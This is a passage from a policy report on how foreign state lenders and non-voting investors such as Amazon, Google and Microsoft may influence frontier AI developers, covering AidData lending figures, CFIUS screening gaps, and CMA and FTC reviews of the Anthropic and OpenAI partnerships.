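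### Is there such a lender behind a frontier AI developer?

Parks and colleagues do not name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI among their examples of American borrowers. None of the cases below shows a Chinese state lender backing a frontier AI developer.

The closest case on the list is Amazon, which sells computing capacity to Anthropic. A bank that provides part of Amazon's credit line has no contract with Anthropic and no say in what it does, so the credit line is not evidence of influence over Anthropic. The data centres in northern Virginia are also weak evidence, because a data centre can have many kinds of tenant.

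However, the data stop at the end of 2023, before most of the large AI financing deals, so they can't show who has joined those loans.

### Why the loans are hard to trace

AidData counts the official sources that document each loan, giving larger loans more weight, to measure how easy it is to find information about them. This measure, which Parks and colleagues call discoverability, fell by 62% between 2010 and 2023. Some of the decline might reverse as more documents about recent loans come to light. But Chinese lenders also changed how they lend in four ways that make loans harder to trace.

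#### Offshore borrowers

A borrower may be in a different country from the project its loan pays for. For example, a group of banks lent $1.4 billion to a joint venture registered in the Cayman Islands, which used the money to develop an oil field in Angola. International statistics usually list a loan under the country where the borrower is registered, so this one would appear under the Cayman Islands. According to Parks and colleagues, nearly 20% of Chinese state lending from 2000 to 2023, or $354 billion, had a borrower and a project in different places.

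Many of these borrowers are special purpose vehicles. Worldwide, 66% of Chinese acquisition lending through such vehicles went to those registered outside the target company's country.

Companies have ordinary reasons to use special purpose vehicles, such as lowering taxes and keeping one project's debts separate from the rest of the business. The chip financing for Anthropic's computing uses one. But these vehicles don't usually publish audited accounts, and some places where they register don't require companies to disclose their owners. AidData's *China’s massive overseas lending portfolio shifts course* describes many of the transactions as passing through places with strict banking secrecy rules.

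#### Branches outside China

A Chinese bank can lend from its office in Paris or Singapore instead of from Beijing. Foreign branches and subsidiaries provided 11% of Chinese state lending in 2000 and 30% in 2023. AidData identified 248 of these branches and subsidiaries in 57 jurisdictions and found 43% fewer official sources for their loans than for loans made from mainland China.

A foreign bank's loan can be recorded as domestic debt if the bank lends through a local branch. In March 2023 the Karachi branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) lent $1.3 billion to Pakistan's central bank. Pakistan's government classified the loan as domestic debt because the branch was in Pakistan. World Bank debt statistics also classify lenders by location rather than ownership.

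The Bank for International Settlements, which collects data from central banks, records the nationality of lending banks. But it publishes only totals, so an official couldn't use them to identify who lent to a particular company. AidData also reports that only seven of at least 122 Chinese state-owned lenders are known to contribute data.

#### Syndicates

A Chinese bank may be one of twenty lenders in a syndicated loan. Such loans made up 56% of Chinese state lending in 2023, excluding emergency lending to governments in trouble. In 2000, nearly every loan had a single lender.

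When the Chinese computer maker Lenovo bought IBM's personal computer business in 2005, a syndicate of twenty banks from Asia, Europe and the United States, including ICBC, arranged a $600 million short-term loan. Soon after the purchase, Lenovo replaced it with a loan from China Eximbank, a state bank that supports government policy. According to one account cited by Parks and colleagues, Lenovo avoided China Eximbank at first because the deal was sensitive. Anyone who checked the lenders only on the day of the purchase would have missed China Eximbank.

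A bank can also join a syndicate simply to share the risk and benefit from other banks' checks on the borrower. Chinese lenders use syndicates more in countries with stricter investment screening, which is consistent with an attempt to avoid attention. But these countries are often rich, and large companies in rich countries commonly borrow from syndicates anyway.

Syndicates matter for CFIUS in particular because some foreign lenders in a bank syndicate are exempt from review even after a default.

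#### Non-standard instruments

Credit can take forms other than an ordinary loan. In 2022 a Chinese engineering company agreed to build hospitals in Guyana under a €136 million contract that let the government pay later. The contract gave the government credit, though no bank lent it the money.

AidData classes such arrangements as non-standard credit instruments. Parks and colleagues estimate that these instruments grew from 49% of Chinese state lending in 2014 to 93% in 2023. Official sources disclose 80% more about standard instruments than about non-standard ones.

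Most of the examples involve governments in developing countries, but the technique would also work for an AI company whose supplier delivered equipment now and accepted payment over several years. An official who looked only for bank loans would miss the supplier, even if the company depended on it more than on any bank.

### Lattice, Imagination and Wright USA

Three deals from the 2010s are often used to show how Chinese state money can escape notice. The details below come from Parks and colleagues, who draw on press reports, court records and other accounts.

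Canyon Bridge Capital Partners looked like an American private equity firm, with headquarters in Palo Alto, California. It tried to buy Lattice Semiconductor, an American maker of programmable chips with military uses, for $1.3 billion. In November 2016 Reuters used about a dozen filings in China's company register to trace the firm's money to the State Council, China's cabinet. Nearly two dozen members of Congress objected in a letter to the Treasury secretary, and the deal collapsed in September 2017. By then it had emerged that Canyon Bridge was created to "obscure the source of capital" and so make approval more likely.

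CFIUS reviewed the deal despite the disguise, because Canyon Bridge was trying to buy a whole company. It had to find out who was paying for the purchase.

#### Imagination Technologies

Two months later, Canyon Bridge bought Imagination Technologies, a British company that designs graphics processors, which can also run AI, for £549 million. This time, a Canyon Bridge fund registered in Delaware lent £551.6 million, interest-free, to the English shell company that bought the shares. China Reform Holdings, which the State Council controls, ultimately owned both the fund and the shell company.

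The British prime minister, Theresa May, defended Canyon Bridge's purchase of Imagination by saying that American law regulated the fund. The fund then moved to the Cayman Islands. Canyon Bridge had arranged for Imagination to sell its American subsidiary, MIPS, which put the purchase outside the jurisdiction of CFIUS.

Former staff have made the most serious claims about what followed. Ron Black, who became chief executive in 2018, said in a sworn statement that a China Reform executive told him in 2019 to report directly to China Reform and start transferring Imagination's technology to China. Black resigned in April 2020, after an attempt to put four China Reform representatives on the board. In December 2024 two former senior employees told The Guardian that Imagination had licensed its designs to two Chinese AI chip companies and trained them so thoroughly that they might learn to replicate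 Imagination's expertise.

If these accounts are accurate, the owner sought access to Imagination's secrets and tried to direct the company. But its power came from owning the shares, and the loan only moved money within the group. A law that covered the share purchase would have been enough to catch the deal. The UK's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022, more than four years after the purchase.

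#### Wright USA

In May 2015 four Chinese state banks lent $1.2 billion to a Cayman Islands vehicle belonging to Fosun, a Chinese conglomerate. Six more companies, in the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands, stood between the vehicle and Fosun's three founders. The vehicle used the money to buy 80% of Ironshore, a Bermuda-based insurer. Ironshore owned Wright USA, an American business that sold liability insurance to CIA and FBI officials.

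Fosun completed the purchase in November 2015 without notifying CFIUS, which began a review the next month. Fosun sold Wright USA in September 2016. The fear was that Chinese intelligence could have obtained the names and addresses of thousands of American officials, many of them undercover. Parks and colleagues report suspicions of a breach but no proof.

CFIUS gained wider powers in 2018, but a similar purchase might still not require a filing today. The mandatory filing rule for state-owned investors would not apply, because Fosun's founders were private individuals and borrowing from state banks does not give the state a shareholding. CFIUS could review the purchase without a filing, but it might have to find out about the purchase on its own.

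In each of these deals, a Chinese investor bought or tried to buy a company. None shows a Chinese lender using covenants to influence an American borrower that remained independent.

### What happened after countries tightened screening

AidData compared Chinese state lending before and after 15 developed countries strengthened their screening laws. For the United States, the dividing line was 2020, when the rules under the 2018 reform took effect. According to Parks and colleagues, average annual lending changed as follows:

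| | Acquisition lending | New-project lending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | down 62% | down 25% |
| Australia | down 73% | down 7% |
| All 15 countries | down 66% | down 30% |

Parks and colleagues warn that these before-and-after comparisons do not measure the effect of screening. A rush of Chinese acquisitions can lead a government to tighten its rules, and if it does so at the peak of a boom, lending is likely to fall afterwards even if the rules have no effect. The American rules also took effect just before the pandemic disrupted investment everywhere.

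The smaller fall in new-project lending is some evidence that screening works. The United States is not among the ten countries that AidData lists as screening new projects in 2023, so tighter rules should affect acquisitions more than new projects. Australia weakens this argument because it screens new projects, yet lending for them barely fell.

Australia's 2022 reform is also an odd example of tightening. Parks and colleagues note that it widened the moneylending exemption and raised some ownership thresholds, both of which eased the rules for foreign investors or lenders. Those changes are unlikely to explain the 73% fall in acquisition lending.

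Neither column includes corporate credit lines, the largest category of Chinese state lending to the United States. The United States was among the 20 countries where annual Chinese state lending grew most between 2018 and 2023, so total lending to American borrowers grew while acquisition lending shrank. One would expect this pattern if screening discouraged share purchases but not ordinary loans, though the figures can't prove that it did.

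### What CFIUS can find out

CFIUS has staff who look for deals that the parties never reported. CFIUS lists their sources as other agencies, public tips, classified reporting, the media, members of Congress, commercial databases and companies that come forward themselves. Its annual report for 2025, which appeared on 7 August 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026), gives the results of the search:

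| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential unreported deals investigated | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 12 | 9 |

The 2024 figures come from *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, an alert on the law firm Wiley's website. In 2025, CFIUS staff started with thousands of potential deals and investigated 90. About one in seven official inquiries led to a request for a filing. Parties to two other deals filed on their own after CFIUS contacted them, bringing the total number of such filings to 11, down from 17 in 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

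These figures can't establish how well the search works, because nobody knows how many deals CFIUS should have found. Most of the deals it dropped may have been harmless or outside its powers. CFIUS may also have had too little time, since the funding gaps of 2025 paused its deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

CFIUS can still act on a late discovery, because its power to call in a deal never expires. After the foreign purchase of Jupiter Systems had closed, the president ordered the buyer to sell the company, according to the Wiley alert.

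For loans, the main problem is that the staff search for unreported covered transactions, and an ordinary foreign loan isn't one. If they came across a Chinese state bank's loan to an AI developer, they could do little more than note it and watch for a default. The annual report's account of the search doesn't give separate figures for loans.

CFIUS tries to look behind shell companies. According to Parks and colleagues, Paul Rosen, then the Treasury official responsible for investment security, told Congress in May 2023 that his staff were investigating who put money into investment funds and what information those investors received. Asking who lends to a fund or to the companies it owns would be a further step.

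### American beneficial ownership reports

This work should be easier with a register of beneficial owners, the people or states that ultimately own or control companies. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The reports are not public, but national security agencies can ask to see them.

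In March 2025 an interim FinCEN rule exempted every company formed in the United States, including those with foreign owners, which removed most companies from the beneficial ownership reporting system. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they did not have to name beneficial owners who were American. FinCEN planned to issue a final rule, which could change the details.

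Under the interim rule, a foreign government could set up a Delaware shell company without reporting its ownership to FinCEN. A Cayman Islands company would have to report only if it registered in an American state. A vehicle like the one that bought Ironshore might never need to register, because it could borrow from Chinese banks and buy a Bermuda insurer without doing business in the United States itself.

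Officials would have learned little about lenders even under the original system. Its definition of a beneficial owner excluded creditors whose only rights were to repayment and to the covenants that protect it. It treated instruments convertible into shares as ownership interests, so the holder of a large enough convertible note could have counted as a beneficial owner. But any frontier AI developer would have escaped the reporting requirement, because the system exempted companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in US sales.

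### Tracing an invented loan

Suppose a Cayman Islands company borrows $2 billion to buy chips, which it leases to an American AI developer. Three Chinese state banks each lend $360 million, or 18% of the total, from their branches in Luxembourg, London and Hong Kong. Western banks lend the rest. The company isn't registered in any American state.

| Record | What it would contain |
| --- | --- |
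| The developer's accounts | The lease, but probably not the names of the Cayman company's lenders |
| International banking statistics | Loans to a Cayman borrower, published only as part of larger totals |
| FinCEN's ownership reports | Nothing, because the borrower isn't registered in a state |
| CFIUS files | Probably nothing, because the loan is ordinary |
| The syndicate's own records | Every lender and its share |

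Under the usual majority rule, none of the three Chinese banks could waive a breach or demand repayment alone, but together they hold 54% and could do either. State banks compete with one another, so these three might never act together. Still, an official who saw three separate lenders in three cities would have no reason to ask whether they might. Japan's loan test partly addresses this by adding together loans from bodies of the same government, though it exempts banks.

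One bank in a syndicate usually acts as its agent, collecting payments and keeping a list of the lenders. That list might show only the branches' names, but officials would easily recognise three Chinese state banks from them. An investment fund backed by Chinese state money would be harder to identify, because officials would also have to trace the fund's own investors and lenders.

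## Convertible notes and cloud contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic and OpenAI while holding few or no votes. Competition officials in the United Kingdom and the United States have read many of their contracts and internal documents, so these are the best documented cases of influence over AI developers without votes. They show where such influence comes from and how an authority can test for it, although all three investors are American and none of the cases involves foreign influence on the United States.

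### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, buying $1.25 billion of them in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The notes could convert only into non-voting shares. Amazon also got the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The published list of its rights includes no board seat, although the CMA deleted some items for confidentiality.

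Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, bought non-voting shares in Anthropic and notes that convert into them. It also got consultation rights but no board seat, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

Both investments have grown much larger since then. By early 2026 Amazon's $8 billion investment was worth more than $70 billion, and Amazon had committed up to $25 billion, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*. A new funding round converted some of Amazon's notes into preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares for repayment. Amazon valued its non-voting preferred stock at $14.8 billion at the end of December and $32.0 billion at the end of March, according to the quarterly filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). A higher share price accounted for $12.3 billion of the increase,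 and the converted notes probably account for most of the rest. Amazon bought another $10 billion of this stock in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Google committed an additional $40 billion in April, Fortune (2026) reports.

Anthropic's listing documents give the position after its shares began trading in November 2026:

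| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class N shares | about 1.92 billion | about 1.77 billion |
| Share of the whole company | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Value at the $83 offer price | about $159 billion | about $147 billion |
| Votes from these shares | None | None |

The values come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Google's stake includes shares it bought alongside the public offering, in a $26 billion private sale to seven technology companies. The independent trust that holds Anthropic's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

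Amazon also still holds convertible notes. If it converted all of them, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The remaining notes would therefore convert into about 1.56 billion shares, worth $129 billion at the offer price. A cap limits Amazon's stake, and Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap.

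That wording suggests that Amazon could lift the cap itself. If a foreign investor held the same notes, CFIUS would have good reason to consider the full 23.8% straight away, because the investor may well control conversion and the prospectus gives the percentage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi recommends treating Anthropic's convertible notes as already converted. That is sensible for working out who will share in the profits, but it makes no difference to voting power, because Amazon's Class N shares would carry no votes even at 23.8%.

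The listing documents disclose less about smaller investors. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the documents disclose only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders, and don't individually name investment firms that hold less than 5% and sold no shares in the offering. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $54 billion. The Singaporean state fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion, but that figure comes from press reports. Even a record public offering therefore doesn't give officials a full list of foreign investors, let alone lenders.

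Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic much of its computing capacity. Amazon announced with its first-quarter results that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips, which would use roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

### Microsoft at OpenAI

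Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2025, including $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes how little formal power this gave Microsoft. OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the company's strategy and daily management. Microsoft had only the voting rights that typically protect a financial investor, and OpenAI's structure capped Microsoft's profits at a multiple of its investment.

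Microsoft also never appointed a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit, though its 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to. The 2023 agreements removed that right. From December 2023 Microsoft could send a non-voting observer, but it gave up that right in July 2024.

Its commercial contracts gave it much more. They also changed in January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating:

| | 2023 agreements | After January 2025 |
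| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing for research and training | Microsoft was the only supplier | Microsoft had a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI could build some capacity with others |
| Computing for OpenAI's API, through which other companies use its models | Microsoft only | Microsoft only |
| OpenAI's intellectual property | Exclusive licence for Microsoft, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence | No change announced |
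| Income from the technology | Each company shared revenue with the other | No change announced |

The right of first refusal required OpenAI to offer new business to Microsoft before taking it elsewhere. The exclusive licence did not stop OpenAI from using its own technology.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. When the CMA decided its case in March 2025, Microsoft's stake and rights in the new company were still uncertain, so the CMA's findings describe Microsoft's influence before the restructuring. The new terms could have increased that influence, for example if Microsoft's new shares carried votes it did not have before. They could also have reduced it, if easier access to other investors made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft.

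### How the CMA tests for influence

The CMA can review a deal only if it brings two companies under common ownership or control. It recognises three levels of control:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect a company's policy materially, for example by blocking some of its plans.
- **De facto control** is the ability to determine that policy without holding a majority of the votes.
- **A controlling interest** is outright legal control.

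"Policy" means how the company runs its business, including its strategy and commercial goals. Moving to a higher level of control can count as a new deal, so an investor that already has material influence can be reviewed again if it gains de facto control.

The deal must also be large enough. In the Anthropic cases, either Anthropic's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from the deal or from when the CMA learned the material facts, whichever is later.

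To judge influence, the CMA looks at votes, board seats, supply contracts, funding and the investor's expertise, and considers them together. It also reads internal documents, which can reveal how managers behave when the contract leaves them a choice. It applied this test to three AI partnerships, with three different outcomes:

| | Did the investor have influence? | Why the CMA could not review the deal |
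| --- | --- | --- |
| **Amazon and Anthropic**, September 2024 | Undecided | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| **Google and Anthropic**, November 2024 | No material influence | Without influence there was no deal to review |
| **Microsoft and OpenAI**, March 2025 | A high level of material influence, but not control | The influence dated from 2019, and it was too late to review that |

#### Amazon: too small to review

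The CMA found that compute contracts, distribution agreements and consultation rights could all contribute to material influence in some circumstances. It did not decide whether Amazon had such influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least a quarter.

A similar case would probably pass the turnover test today. At the exchange rate the CMA used that November, £70 million is about $88 million, or less than 0.3% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue for the first nine months of 2026. However, the CMA would still need a new increase in Amazon's influence to review, and converting notes into non-voting shares might not count as one.

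The British screening law discussed earlier sets no minimum turnover, and the government can often review older deals. A competition authority can reasonably ignore a company that sells little in its country, but a developer's technology may be sensitive long before the developer has many customers.

#### Google: several investors and several suppliers

In Google's case, the CMA did assess influence and decided that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat, and Anthropic knew of no trustee of its controlling trust who had worked at Google.

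The CMA gave more thought to Google's consultation rights, because in principle an investor could use such rights to influence a company. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their aims might differ from Google's. The CMA discounted Google's technical expertise for a similar reason, since Anthropic's managers could also turn to Amazon and other knowledgeable investors.

The supply contracts gave Google little influence over Anthropic because Anthropic had avoided depending on one company. It used Amazon as its main cloud provider, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. None of Google's contracts required Anthropic to get Google's consent for a course of action. The two companies often communicated, but mostly about technical matters, and the internal documents did not show Anthropic deferring to Google's interests.

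This reasoning depends heavily on Amazon's involvement. If Amazon had withdrawn, Google might have gained material influence over Anthropic through the same contracts.

Google and Anthropic set out some of Google's rights in a side letter, a separate agreement that adds to the main contract, so an official who had examined only the main investment contract would have missed them. The companies signed the first version of the letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

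#### Microsoft: influence without control

Microsoft accepted during the inquiry that it had been able to exercise material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not investigated the 2019 investment because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and the industry was young. By the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for investigating that investment had passed. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft's material influence had since increased to de facto control.

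The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 prompted the inquiry. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later it hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory, then offered jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to join him. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On 21 November OpenAI announced his return and the replacement of most of its board.

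The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. The board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, and his executives and staff also helped to bring him back. Still, the CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Microsoft had no director and no vote on the matter, but it could apply pressure because it had the money to hire OpenAI's staff and knew the company well, which few banks or foreign funds could match.

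The evidence from ordinary business was less dramatic but probably more important. As OpenAI's largest funder, Microsoft exerted considerable influence over its commercial policy. Microsoft's control of computing capacity also let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, and made it harder for OpenAI to work with some businesses that used other clouds. The published decision omits many details, so outsiders can't judge how serious each episode was.

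In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not happen, but the published text does not show that Microsoft stopped it. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage over inputs that OpenAI considered critical. OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring with Microsoft when it gave those examples, so it had a reason to emphasise the pressure. Its earlier denial is also hard to accept, since Microsoft admitted to having material influence.

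Even one of Microsoft's routine investor protections seems to have mattered in those negotiations. OpenAI complained that Microsoft was using it to gain more influence, and the CMA found that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. The CFIUS exclusion for standard minority protections is sensible in general, but such a protection can become a bargaining tool when the company urgently needs the investor's consent.

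The CMA had several reasons for concluding that Microsoft did not determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI chose which models to build. It launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses that, according to Microsoft, directly targeted Microsoft's customers. It had also raised money from other investors, obtained a credit line from several banks and begun to buy computing capacity elsewhere.

Microsoft announced the looser computing terms only six weeks before the CMA's decision, which expressly relied on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the partnership changed during the 15-month inquiry. The campaign group Foxglove called the CMA "defanged" after the government had asked regulators to support economic growth, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. The CMA's published reasons are consistent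 with a simpler explanation, that OpenAI really had become less dependent. But a year earlier, the CMA would have had weaker evidence of OpenAI's independence.

### What the Federal Trade Commission staff found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, studied the same three partnerships. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to hand over information, and its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

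The staff found that the agreements gave the investors consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees". Some let an investor influence the developer through board seats or consultation, and some required the developer to give the investor exclusive or preferential treatment. The agreements also left open the possibility of the investors later buying the developers outright.

The findings on information are the most relevant to national security. Depending on the partnership, the investor could get:

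- intellectual property from the developer's most advanced models
- data on how the models perform and what computing the developer will need
- the developer's finances, customer usage and revenue
- knowledge gained by placing its engineers inside the developer, or from designing chips together

Unlike an ordinary lender, a cloud provider that also invests in a developer may see its technology as well as its finances, and may need some of the technical information to provide its services. Such access is one of the three harms that governments fear from foreign owners. In their report, the FTC staff warned that the investors could use this information to develop competing products, but did not accuse any of them of doing so.

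#### Money that returns to the investor

The agreements also required the developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The staff call this "circular spending".

Suppose a cloud company buys a $5 billion convertible note and the developer agrees to spend $3 billion of the money on that company's cloud services. If providing those services costs the cloud company $2 billion, its net outlay is $4 billion ($5 billion − $3 billion + $2 billion), but it still holds a $5 billion note. The developer can spend only the remaining $2 billion as it likes.

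This can be a fair bargain, because a developer would spend much of its money on computing anyway. But it ties the developer's financing to its supply of computing. The developer builds its software around the investor's systems, which makes switching providers more expensive, and it may then turn to the same investor for more money. An official who reviewed the note and the cloud contract separately would see two ordinary deals.

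#### How much weight to give the study

The staff report does not assess whether anyone broke the law. It combines or anonymises some information to protect commercial secrets, and not every term it describes applies to every partnership. It relies on documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considers the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. The staff had access to contracts that outsiders could not read, so the report is good evidence that these rights existed, though weaker evidence of how often anyone used them.

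If a foreign cloud company had held the rights that Microsoft had in 2024, CFIUS might not have been able to review them all. The CMA found that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy, and CFIUS might likewise have found no control. Under today's rules, the licence to OpenAI's technology might not let CFIUS review the deal as a non-controlling investment either, because frontier models probably no longer count as a critical technology.

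### Does dependence on a supplier amount to control?

In a submission to the CMA published by the free-expression group Article 19 (2024), campaigners argued that large technology companies had structured these partnerships to bring developers under their control while avoiding scrutiny. The trade association CCIA (2024) disagreed, telling the CMA that Amazon had taken only a minority stake, that its deal with Anthropic was not exclusive and that Anthropic remained a separate company.

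Settling the disagreement requires knowing whether the developer could refuse its supplier's demands. The lack of votes is not enough evidence, because an investor might accept non-voting shares to avoid a merger review, but a developer's founders might also insist on them to keep control.

A frontier AI developer without enough computing capacity can't train new models or serve its customers. Moving to another supplier takes time, particularly when the developer has adapted its software to chips that only one company makes. OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity, but Amazon reported in its first-quarter 2026 results that this would begin only in 2027. A developer in a dispute with its main supplier might have to wait many months for a replacement.

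The CMA's findings on Microsoft support this argument, because they show that Microsoft could use computing to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI even after the January 2025 changes. But this influence did not amount to control, since OpenAI made important decisions that did not suit Microsoft.

#### The investors need the developers too

The most common reply is that each side depends on the other. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of its pre-tax profit. Fortune reports that nearly half of Alphabet's record profit that quarter came from revaluing its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, both investors would lose a large investment and one of their largest cloud customers.

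That makes it unlikely that either would cut Anthropic off, but it doesn't rule out smaller demands. Suppose Amazon could win a concession worth $10 billion to its own business that reduced Anthropic's value by $20 billion. With 14.7% of the shares, Amazon would lose about $2.9 billion on its stake and gain about $7.1 billion overall. With 23.8%, it would lose about $4.8 billion on its stake and gain about $5.2 billion overall. A larger stake makes harmful demands less attractive, but other shareholders still bear most of the loss if the investor holds only a minority of the shares.

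Amazon also has less to lose than Anthropic. Before the listing, Asianet Newsable estimated that Amazon's 14.7% stake in Anthropic would be worth about 5% of Amazon's own market value. Amazon could survive losing that, but Anthropic might struggle to keep its models running if it suddenly lost Amazon's chips.

A politically motivated investor might also accept a fall in the value of its shares as the price of slowing an American developer down.

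#### The developers have added suppliers

The other reply is that neither developer now relies on a single company. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's October filing listed computing contracts worth roughly $637 billion in total with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. OpenAI has added Amazon, as well as Oracle and SoftBank through its Stargate data-centre project.

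Having several suppliers is better evidence against control than mutual dependence is, because a developer can use competition between them to negotiate better terms. It was also central to the CMA's decision on Google, although the CMA cautioned that a supplier can have material influence without being the only one.

A developer with many suppliers can also be less independent than it appears. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, four of the seven companies with Anthropic contracts, also own Anthropic shares. They compete with one another and have no obvious reason to act together. But if one withdrew, the others could replace it only if they had spare chips, and they may not have enough while demand is high.

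#### When dependence becomes influence

A supplier usually can't stop serving a developer that pays its bills, because that would breach the contract. The supplier has the most influence when the developer needs something the contract doesn't already cover.

That happened at OpenAI, whose demand for computing grew rapidly while the 2023 agreement required it to buy from Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft had to sign additional computing agreements, and Microsoft had to waive its exclusive rights before OpenAI could build more capacity with others. Like a company that has breached a loan covenant, a developer in this position needs a waiver from another company, which can refuse or ask for something in return.

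Unlike a covenant breach, which usually has a definite date, a shortage of computing builds up gradually, and the developer can respond by delaying a model or limiting its customers' use. A shortage can also arise at a successful company. OpenAI needed more computing from Microsoft because demand for its products was growing, so an official who looked for influence only at developers in financial trouble would have missed this case.

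## Foreign lenders around OpenAI, xAI and their data centres

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American, so US investment screening does not cover their influence over OpenAI and Anthropic. Foreign banks and state funds also finance the industry. Some lend to developers, while others lend to the developers' shareholders or to the companies that own their chips and data centres. A bank may be able to limit OpenAI's spending if it lends to the company, or take over a data centre OpenAI uses if it lends to the landlord.

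### Banks behind the credit lines

OpenAI named nine banks when it announced its $4 billion credit line in October 2024. Five are American, and the others are Santander of Spain, Sumitomo Mitsui of Japan, UBS of Switzerland and HSBC of the United Kingdom. Anthropic arranged a $2.5 billion credit line in May 2025 with seven banks, three of them foreign: Barclays, Royal Bank of Canada and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ.

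The announcements did not give each bank's share. If the shares were equal, the foreign banks would hold 44% of OpenAI's credit line and 43% of Anthropic's. Under the usual majority rule, neither group could waive a breach or demand repayment without an American bank's vote. Either group could block a waiver that needed two thirds of the votes if its members voted together, but they come from several countries and compete with one another. No foreign state owns any of them.

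The banks also gained little bargaining power from the credit lines. OpenAI had not drawn on its line by November 2025, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, and credit lines made up only about a tenth of Anthropic's liquidity in September 2026. Both companies may have added lenders since they published those lists. Anthropic's current terms should be easier to check than OpenAI's, because a company that lists its shares in the United States generally has to file its material contracts, though it can black out some parts.

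Of the three harms, lenders directing a company's decisions is the most plausible here, because loan covenants can limit a company's spending. That would matter only at a developer short of cash, which Anthropic is not. The banks would normally see accounts and forecasts rather than model weights, and losing an unused credit line would not stop a model from running. These announcements give no sign that a foreign bank has tried to influence either company.

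### xAI's debt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took on substantial debt early. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley, which arranged the deal, said that xAI had raised $5 billion through secured notes and loans, alongside $5 billion of new equity. Investors can usually resell such notes and loans, so the lenders today may not be the ones that first provided the money.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which changes how CFIUS would treat a foreign investor. American export rules control SpaceX's rockets as defence items, so the combined company works with critical technologies even if its AI models aren't classed as critical themselves. A foreign investor that bought a small stake in SpaceX with a board seat would probably have to file with CFIUS in advance, whereas the same stake in OpenAI might need no filing.

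An ordinary foreign lender to SpaceX would still not have to file with CFIUS, however sensitive the company's rockets are. But if the lender were about to take shares after a default, CFIUS would have stronger grounds for a review than if the borrower only trained models.

### The Gulf state funds

Three state-backed investors from the Gulf have put money into frontier AI developers, mostly by buying shares:

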